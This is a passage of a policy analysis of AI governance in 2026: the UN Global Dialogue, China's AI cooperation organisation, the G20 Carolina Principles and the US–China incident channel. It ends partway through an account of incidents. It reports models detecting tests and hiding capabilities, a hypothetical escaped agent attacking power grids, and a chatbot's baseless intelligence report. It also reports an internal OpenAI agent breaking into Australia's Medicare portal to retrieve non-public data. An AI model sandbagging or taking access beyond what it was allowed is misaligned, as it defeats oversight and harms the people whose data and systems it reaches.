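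Sharing warnings also depends on access to the models. Anthropic says the British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the directive of 12 June covered every foreign national, which as written included the institute's British staff. Unless allies persuade Washington to exempt their testers, a future ban could end their use of a model and their ability to test it at the same time.

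## Competing claims to write the rules, July to September 2026

The June hold on Anthropic's models reminded other governments how little say they had over frontier AI. Over the next three months, three meetings produced different answers on who should write the rules. The UN gave every government a seat in Geneva, China gathered founding members for its own organisation in Shanghai, and G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, left the rules to each country.

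| | Geneva, 6–7 July | Shanghai, 17–20 July | Chapel Hill, 1–2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should write the rules | All governments, with advice from scientists and other groups | Governments together, with China as a partner for developing countries | Each country for itself |
| Main reason | AI affects everyone, but few can shape it | Every country has an equal right to AI | Innovation and growth |
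| Main result | A summary by the two co-chairs | An agreement to found an organisation, signed by 29 countries | 24 voluntary principles |

### The first UN dialogue

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening session in Geneva that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so roughly 30 countries were absent. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives a figure of over 170, which may reflect registrations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations attended.

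Speakers had little time to negotiate. Each government had three minutes and each group of governments had five, after which the microphone switched off automatically. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Uruguay's representative ran out of time partway through the last of four requests on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries.

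Uruguay's representative called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the bloc and requested permanent capacity-building, voluntary funding to pay for it, practical results from the dialogue and better coordination within the UN. Zambia then spoke for a group of governments that promotes capacity-building, and some of the group's requests closely matched China's 2023 initiative. The group wanted AI suppliers to obey the law of each country where people use their products, and urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law. China's minister said Beijing would make full use of this group to help other countries.

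Poorer countries wanted AI safety as well as access and development. Eswatini's prime minister wanted enforceable national and international rules, and said that AI systems must not determine their own growth "outside clear human authority". Cambodia's minister asked for cooperation on monitoring incidents, so that lessons from one country could benefit all.

In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola, a European Commission official speaking for the EU, said that its approach was "grounded in international human rights law". He said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the need for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness", and argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it.

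The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office. According to Tanner and colleagues, she too spoke about adoption, as well as economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Washington and Brussels therefore both wanted more people to use AI. The EU treated regulation as a way to achieve this, while American officials had spent the previous year describing it mainly as an obstacle.

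Aneja and Gupta write in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the United States stayed outside the dialogue or on its edge. "On its edge" is more accurate, since an American official spoke. But dozens of ministers attended and the US government sent an adviser, so it probably did not expect much from the meeting.

After the meeting, the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN, named four areas of emerging agreement, which appear in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

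- AI could do a lot for development if countries gain capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI had been one of the meeting's four themes, but the safety of frontier models is not among the four areas of agreement. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions, for example on AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but the four areas contain none.

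Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the UN process cannot constrain the United States or China, but argues that it can help other countries' rules work together. Costa Rica proposed a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, which Chatham House suggests governments could achieve with shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. If two countries define an "incident" differently, neither can tell whether the other has more accidents or just reports more of them. Countries can agree on a definition without US approval. The next UN session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

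### What the consultation asked

Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This is the consultation's best-known result, but it is easy to overinterpret.

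The form, which OECD (2026) reproduces in its submission, listed seven themes and let each respondent select up to four. The themes were safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity-building; the wider effects of AI on society; compatible approaches to governance; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. The form did not ask respondents to rank the themes, so a group's "first" priority is most likely the one its members selected most often.

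A small difference could produce that result. Suppose that, of 60 governments that answered, 50 selected capacity-building and 48 selected safety. Capacity-building would rank first even though 80% of the governments selected safety. The ITU's announcement gives the order without percentages, so readers cannot tell from it how large the gap was.

The wording also matters, because respondents had to choose the themes that "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". An organisation answering this is partly saying what it plans to work on, which may not be what it considers most important for the world. The OECD explained that its selection reflected what it could contribute. A ministry in a country with no AI developer could train its officials but do very little to test frontier models, so it might select capacity-building even if it was more worried about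 a catastrophe.

Both options were also broad. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could mean preventing loss of control or making a hospital's software reliable. In the UN resolution behind the form, capacity-building includes high-performance computing as well as skills. A government that voted for capacity-building might want its own data centre, or it might want to train inspectors.

Finally, the respondents selected themselves by answering the UN's open call, which IISD reported in *UN calls for inputs to global dialogue on AI governance*. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the most, according to Aneja and Gupta. That is an unusually wide range of voices for AI diplomacy, but it doesn't represent the world's population or even its governments. The ITU also reports that the respondents behind more than 500 submissions wanted the process to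 continue after July, which is unsurprising because they had chosen to take part in it.

The consultation is still useful evidence that participating governments and other groups had different priorities. The speeches in Geneva support this, because the main bloc of developing countries put development first there too. But the consultation can't show that governments care little about safety, or how any group would divide a limited budget between safety and development.

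### The scientific panel's report

The UN's scientific panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. The 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, had written it in about six weeks. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, said all 40 had agreed on its contents and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling."

Some findings support governments that put severe risks first. UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance* quotes the panel's warning of "catastrophic harm", whether AI causes it by itself or people misuse it. Leading models can sometimes detect tests and hide their capabilities, so a good test result is less reassuring than it used to be. In some studies, up to 84% of attacks on coding agents succeeded. Bengio told delegates that no known technical method could yet guarantee that AI would follow human instructions or laws.

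Other findings support governments that put development first. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but current AI serves only a handful well. The panel thinks at least 1,000 more already have the foundations for AI to serve them well. The panel also found that research on AI's economic effects comes mostly from rich countries, large firms and English-speaking settings, so governments elsewhere have to make policy with evidence from other economies.

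The panel did not recommend any policies. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its work as a source of evidence. Their caution makes sense, since the United States had called the panel's creation an overreach.

The report may be neutral about which policy to adopt, but its presenters wanted governments to act, and Bengio ended the presentation with "Please act." One member told delegates that the world urgently needed coordinated international standards, and another said that governance must cover the design of the systems that influence people.

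Aneja and Gupta have nearly the opposite complaint, that the report seldom identifies which companies and governments are responsible for the harms it describes and so gives people little help in holding anyone to account. Naming those responsible would make the report more useful to campaigners but harder for 40 people from different countries and industries to agree on.

The panel's independence is also in dispute. Two days after the presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published an article in Tech Policy Press whose title, as listed by Tanner and colleagues, states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". There are some grounds for concern, since the secretary-general selected the members, the General Assembly appointed them, and Ressa acknowledged that some come from the AI industry. The Chinese member who presented the findings on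 governance also cited China as a country that had empowered others through its work with the UN. Remarks like this make critics suspicious, although a single one, heard through an interpreter, is weak evidence of how the panel wrote its report.

Ressa had already told delegates that the members "answered to no government and no organization". The ITU adds that they serve in a personal capacity and are independent of the UN. A sceptic has no way to check these assurances. In February, Britain asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The panel would answer sceptics more convincingly by publishing those procedures, along with its members' financial interests and the comments of outside reviewers.

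### China's organisation

Ten days after the Geneva meeting ended, China opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xi Jinping gave the main speech. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and Guterres all attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference a year earlier. Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and the organization will probably have its headquarters there.

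China offers to help developing countries build their own AI industries, and presents itself as the alternative to an exclusive club. In Geneva, its minister repeated Beijing's 2023 position that all countries have an equal right to AI, and pointed to Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, which have made AI cheaper to adopt. During the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency published examples of successful AI use from more than 20 countries and a cooperation plan covering eight areas, including computing, open development and security.

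This was an attractive offer to a government that the June hold had just cut off from Fable 5. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens between Washington and Beijing, and doesn't have to meet conditions on human rights.

Some doubt what the organisation will add. At a closed discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants noted that it had no Western signatories and few African or high-level ones. They described it as more about appearances than clear commitments, and said that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Chinese companies don't need a new international organisation to release models. Participants also saw these companies moving towards staged releases for commercial reasons, so the help from open models may become less generous.

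The participants' remarks are anonymous, and the discussion took place only days after the signing, so this is only an early impression. The number of signatories is firmer evidence. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's General Assembly resolution on capacity-building in 2024, about five times as many as signed in Shanghai. Co-sponsoring a resolution creates no further obligations, while joining an organisation may mean paying for it and publicly choosing a side. Many governments that like China's message seem to be waiting to see what membership brings before deciding whether to join.

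It is also unclear whether the organisation will compete with the UN. In Geneva, China's minister called the UN the primary channel for governing AI, and China has good reason to support a forum where most members are developing countries. But an organisation based in Shanghai gives China more control over its agenda and staff. A small foreign ministry with two officials working on technology can't follow both bodies closely.

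Some governments are keeping their options open. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June, and its president was in Shanghai in July. El Salvador also joined Pax Silica, and its ambassador co-chaired the UN dialogue less than two weeks later. Such countries may do better with several competing offers than with one, as long as neither superpower makes them choose.

### The Carolina Principles

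The G20's innovation ministers met in the United States on 1 and 2 September. They set out 24 principles on research, commercial development and adoption in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The principles don't mention AI, but the ministers applied them to AI throughout a longer statement adopted the same day, and said they would use them to build their own policies (G20, 2026).

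Both texts call on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, while still "allowing for engagement in international discussions". In New Delhi in February, governments had agreed to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". In Chapel Hill, ministers reversed the order, making sovereignty the aim and international engagement the exception. They also mentioned only "discussions", not agreements. The wording doesn't forbid a treaty, since signing one is a sovereign act, but a government that opposes a treaty can now quote the G20 in its support.

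The American hosts had wanted language like this for some time. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented rejecting global governance as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty". Other governments can support the same word for different reasons. In Geneva, Lebanon's minister described AI sovereignty as "capability and choice", meaning the ability to understand and secure the systems a country uses, and Eswatini wanted help to build "sovereign capability". Many poorer countries can't achieve sovereignty without help from abroad, whereas Washington uses it as a reason to keep international bodies out.

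China also attended, and its deputy commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The joint texts do not give the UN that role. In them, the ministers call themselves those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which does not establish whether every G20 member was represented.

The ministers preferred to rely on existing laws and regulators, and to write new rules only where those leave a gap. A new AI agency would have to learn how to judge whether a diagnostic tool harms patients, which a medicines agency already knows. The idea also has support outside the United States. Lesotho's deputy prime minister had asked in Geneva for regulation through existing sector authorities, which is also cheaper for a country with few specialists.

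The approach works badly for frontier models, because they don't belong to a sector. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the energy regulator can fine the grid operator for poor security, but it probably has no authority over the company that trained the model. A model could also escape its developer's control before any bank or hospital has bought it. The ministers left room for rules on such problems by accepting new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law can't address. A government that wanted to license frontier developers could cite the principles in its defence.

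The word "safety" does not appear in the 24 principles. Ministers used "secure", "reliable" and "trustworthy" instead, and mentioned risk management in connection with supervised trials. In their longer statement, "safety" appears only once, as a type of data that AI might help trading partners compare. The ministers asked governments to consider what they lose by adopting a technology late, but not what they lose by adopting it too early.

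They also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". A company whose model gives bad answers can lose customers to competitors, but competition does little to prevent harm to people in other countries, because they aren't the ones choosing the model.

Neither text uses the phrase "human rights". The ministers wrote instead that the principles uphold members' existing "commitments to fundamental freedoms". This adds no new commitment, and members will interpret it very differently, since the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia as well as the EU. The ministers did acknowledge the G20's 2019 AI principles, which are based on the OECD's, so they haven't formally abandoned the older language.

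### Development as a reason to coordinate

The development argument for coordinating on AI is that a country without computing power, trained staff or data in its own languages would get much less out of AI than others do, and the gap could grow. Unlike most arguments for coordination, this one doesn't start from a danger that crosses borders, and it would hold even if every model were perfectly safe.

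Markets won't close the gap by themselves. A company may not recover what it spends on collecting data in a small language if the speakers are poor. But once somebody publishes the data, every developer can use them, so it makes sense for many governments to share the expense. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, while public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error". He plans to propose a Global Fund for AI. A fund equal to one per cent of that private investment would have about $5 billion, less than the estimated $7 billion for the hardware of xAI's Colossus supercomputer. It couldn't bring frontier computing to a hundred countries, but it could pay for a lot of language data and training.

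Another argument is about fairness. Kenya's minister said that countries in the Global South risked becoming consumers of technologies they did not shape, while "bearing risks and harms they did not create". A rich country could respond with bilateral aid, but then the recipient would depend on one donor. A shared fund would spread that dependence across several donors, although they may give less when another institution gets the credit.

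Aneja and Gupta reject an assumption behind much of this, that more access to AI is good in itself. The panel's evidence partly supports them. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease linked to diabetes, but it prevented blindness only because clinics were ready to treat the patients it found. A government might help more people in a district with no eye doctors by hiring one than by buying software. This is a good argument against spending money on AI for its own sake, but a weaker one against paying for the capacity to govern AI, because foreign systems will reach most countries whether or not their governments seek them.

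The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society group, made the most ambitious proposal. Its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments to make "common but differentiated responsibilities" a basic norm of AI governance. Under this principle, which comes from climate law, all states share responsibility for a problem, but those that did more to cause it or can better afford to deal with it must do more. For AI, this might mean that countries hosting frontier developers must require tests and pay into a fund, while poorer countries get money and more time to comply.

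The principle fits frontier AI well in one respect, because companies in two countries build most of the models. But deciding which countries belong in which group is difficult. China negotiates at the UN alongside developing countries but has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power. If governments copied the division used in climate talks, China would have light duties. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar weakness because it set limits only for wealthy countries.

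Lighter duties would also worsen weakest-link risks, such as the theft of a model's weights from a poorly protected data centre. Governments could instead base duties on capability and help on income. Any country with a data centre above a certain size would have to meet the same security rules, and poor countries would get help to pay for them. In Geneva, the Group of 77 called only for voluntary funding. The South Centre (2026) wants commitments backed by money and measurable progress.

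### Where development helps or hinders work on severe risks

Capacity-building can reduce severe risks directly. Ressa told ministers that most of their countries "cannot yet test these systems". A regulator that can investigate an incident in Phnom Penh may find a flaw that also threatens people elsewhere. Testers who speak other languages can check whether a model's safeguards fail outside English. The group Zambia spoke for asked for shared risk assessments and safety test data, so some developing countries already see this work as part of development.

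The two aims also compete for diplomats' time. The more of a two-day meeting they spend on funding, the less they have to discuss loss of control. Governments that need each other's support may also settle on the subject that nobody opposes, as they did in New Delhi.

The sharpest conflict is over open models. China's minister called open-source AI "a shared asset for all humanity", and many developing countries agree, because a downloaded model is cheap to adapt. But a government can't recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. Much of what poorer countries want from AI, such as crop forecasts or medical screening, doesn't require a frontier model, and releasing systems for these uses openly is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

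For the most powerful models, a company could keep the weights on its own computers and sell access at a low price. That would be safer, but the June hold showed that a foreign government can end such access in an evening. Developing countries would have more reason to accept this arrangement if the governments hosting frontier developers guaranteed not to cut off access without notice. Neither the Geneva co-chairs' four areas of agreement nor the Carolina Principles include such a guarantee.

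## Why the United States and China discuss AI risk with each other, 2024 to 2026

The G20 ministers who met in Chapel Hill in early September 2026 left AI rules to each country. About three weeks later, the United States, which had hosted the meeting, agreed with China to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two positions can be reconciled because in a bilateral arrangement nobody can outvote the United States, and no international official gains power over its companies.

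### Why rivals might cooperate on a few risks

If an AI agent escaped from a company's computers in California and started breaking into the networks of Chinese power stations, it would look to Chinese officials like an American attack. If American officials called to say it was an accident, the Chinese would have good reason to doubt them, since an attacker would say the same. But the Americans could also share the technical details needed to block the agent, which a real attacker would be unlikely to do. China would suffer less damage and the United States would be less likely to face retaliation for something it had not ordered, so both would gain even if each still hoped to build the best AI first.

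Misuse gives them a similar reason to talk. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Terrorist misuse is a weakest-link risk, so each country's protection depends partly on the other's safeguards.

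AI can also lead armed forces to misread each other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot's report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, so the details remain uncertain.

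The GCSP article lists four dangers that the major powers supposedly all recognise: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. Even if the United States and China both recognise these dangers, they may want to use AI for cyber operations or propaganda against each other. Their clearest common interest is preventing accidents and terrorism, because neither government wants those to happen at all.

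### What rivals can share safely

Cooperation on safety can still help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that two areas, verification and shared protocols, may be suitable for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for doing something safely.

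By that standard, a warning about an incident usually gives little away. The other side learns what went wrong and how to stop it. But if the sender's own systems have the same flaw, a rival also learns where to attack. A government could reduce that danger by fixing its own systems first, but the longer that took, the less useful the warning would be.

Testing methods vary more in how much sharing them reveals. Two institutes could agree to run every test several times and keep full records without learning anything about each other's models. But if one disclosed that its best model had succeeded in 40 of 50 simulated cyberattacks, it would reveal a military capability. A test's content can be sensitive too. A list of questions about making a pathogen shows which steps experts consider hardest, and techniques for getting a model to perform at its best would help a rival get more out of its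 own models.

Each side can also learn from test results how close the race is, and rivals that know they are nearly level may cut back on safety, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. However, public rankings already suggest that the two countries are close. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model was only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard of users' preferences, meaning users would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time. Users' preferences reveal little about a model's ability to attack a power grid, so governments still have information to hide. Comparing test procedures without sharing results would hardly add to the incentive to cut back on safety.

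### What both governments put in writing

| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first session on AI risk took place | US: concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China: objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | China: a planned memorandum on military crisis communications; Xi's call for human control of AI |
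| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No shared commitment on AI | US: humans in military decisions; "joint guardrails". China: Xi's call for human control of AI |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Each government published its own account, in which it mostly repeated its complaints about the other. They issued no joint statement and held no second session before Biden left office.

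The two presidents achieved more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments wrote afterwards that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military AI prudently. This is the clearest commitment on AI that the two have made, but they gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. They did not define human control or provide any way to check it. An officer who has five minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control, but may have no time to question the warning.

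Economic officials prepared the September 2026 agreement. When they met in New York before the summit, they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments then published almost identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both said they would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish a bilateral channel for incidents. The American version uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese version uses "AI", because President Trump dislikes the usual term. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, and China said "in" November.

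China also reported that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a case like the cargo ship's, the memorandum could matter more than a channel for AI incidents, because the ship's captain and the Chinese navy would have needed to reach American commanders, not AI specialists.

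On 10 November, Bessent said that the next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

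Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In the official Chinese account, published by Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account presents these statements as each president's own remarks. Its passage on what the two sides agreed covers an action plan for the relationship and does not mention AI, the dialogue or the channel.

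The next day Bessent went much further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account includes no such agreement. Bessent may have been describing a real conversation, but nobody can hold China to it until Beijing confirms it.

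In the same interview, Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, once as a rule about "any" decision and once as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile would break the first rule but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

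In the cargo ship case, humans were involved throughout the operation and still sent the aircraft. A senior analyst who had the time and authority to question the machine's report stopped the operation. A useful rule would therefore have to require an independent check of the evidence, and a foreign government would find it very hard to confirm that such checks take place.

### What Trump's statements suggest about his motives

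Trump had shown little interest in AI risk before Xi's visit. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). At the White House ten days later, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews reports. His administration still announced the dialogue and the channel the next day.

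Trump's tone softened in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

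Trump's condition for accepting guardrails hardly changed between September and November. Both times, he judged them by whether the United States would lose its lead. A domestic law fails that test if it slows only American companies, but a joint rule might pass because it would slow Chinese companies too. On this reading, Trump moved from rejecting restraint to considering restraint that also binds China, as a leader in an assurance game would, without necessarily becoming much more worried about AI.

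He may also have wanted an achievement to announce. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that the AI agreement came out of trade talks, in a package with lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal and two pandas for an American zoo. An AI dialogue also let him show concern without regulating anybody, after weeks in which prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation. His statements fit both explanations, because none of them commits an American company to anything.

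In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He then championed the dialogue. A government that believes this has good reason to refuse limits on its own progress, but it can still exchange warnings, since they barely affect who wins. So far, the two governments have agreed only to cooperation that is compatible with this view.

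### China's reasons and its rules at home

In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI" and keep it under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also said they should "draw on each other’s strengths, not guard against each other", which is probably another complaint about American limits on chip exports.

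The talks also appeal to China because a dialogue between two AI powers gives it equal standing with the United States. Beijing describes the relationship it wants as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". But a two-power dialogue is somewhat at odds with China's condemnation of exclusive clubs and its founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Two reports from the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference set out the case for cooperation at greater length. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting run by China's internet regulator. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the first report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), published in November 2025. Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China joined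 them for the second, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November 2026. The programme has foreign contributors, but Chinese institutions did the writing. The second report states that it does not represent any country's position.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that no country can control AI's risks alone, and want a system centred on the UN. They criticise "export controls and technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety. This matches Beijing's position closely. Qiao and colleagues focus more on practical measures, such as comparable safety tests, joint responses to incidents and ways to verify companies' commitments. They leave out military AI.

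China's domestic measures give some support to its stated concern. Its binding 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public but not models that a company uses only internally, and it later required labels on AI-generated content. These rules mostly concern what people see. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China issued in 2024 and updated in 2025, mentions loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

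The GCSP article adds that a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee has a separate tier for systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or more. A second framework, by the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia, calls for tests of extreme risks before a model's release. Both suggest that Chinese experts take severe risks seriously. They are weaker evidence about the leadership, because a laboratory's own framework doesn't bind its competitors. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 also relies on developers to volunteer, so each government is asking the other to take precautions that it does not fully require at home.

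### Doubts about the talks

One objection is that talks give more time to whichever side is behind. China could keep the United States talking about safety while Chinese companies catch up. This would be a serious problem if the United States had agreed to pause training or relax its chip controls in the meantime, but it has done neither. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent. The objection would be much stronger if the talks turned to limits on development.

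Critics also doubt that either side can check what the other reports. Engineers can partly verify a warning by looking for the flaw it describes, but a government may hide an embarrassing accident, especially one that involves its armed forces, and the other side may never find out.

A government may also be unaware of the accident. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Governments can only tell each other what companies have told them, so mandatory domestic reporting would improve communication between them more than another summit would.

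EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Huxiu adds that the two sides have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat. If each decides alone, one may send dozens of alerts while the other sends none, and both will think they are complying.

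The GCSP article suggests that serious incidents should include the theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant loss of control, and that they should be reported within about 72 hours. The list is a sensible starting point, but 72 hours is far too slow for an agent that is spreading through power companies' networks. The channel would need at least two deadlines, one for a first alert within an hour or so and a later one for a fuller explanation.

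A well-designed channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing therefore need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Officials who exchange minor incident reports every month are more likely to recognise a genuine warning and to answer a call when relations are bad.

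The last objection is that other disputes will destroy whatever trust the talks create. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bessent said after Shenzhen that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. American officials who believe Chinese companies are copying American models will be reluctant to give Chinese testers details about how those models work.

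So far the disputes have not stopped the talks. Chinese negotiators came to New York 12 days after the distillation accusation, and Xi met Trump after the new chip restrictions. The American trade representative had said chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. Keeping the two subjects separate lets both sides discuss accidents without first settling who may buy which chips. It also limits what the talks can achieve, because a deal to restrain frontier development would have to cover the chips that make it possible.

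The arrangement gives other countries no direct benefit, because the channel is bilateral and the published wording does not provide for passing warnings to anyone else. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai, the US government might hear about it within hours, while hospitals in Jakarta would depend on the American or Chinese government choosing to tell Indonesia.

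## Incidents, loss of control and Britain's proposal, autumn 2026

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March 2026, argued that governments may not agree on serious rules for AI until the consequences of doing nothing become unacceptable (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026). It said that the United States and China put national advantage first, and that better summits would not change this. In a crisis, however, governments have less time to object and find it harder to defend a veto.

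Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new capital rules for banks. But they warned that crises "have not reliably produced good governance." In their case studies, governments did best when they already had institutions, experts and monitoring in place. They therefore recommended drafting treaties in advance and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

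Two incidents that became public in the autumn of 2026 were a small test of this idea.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was for internal use, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

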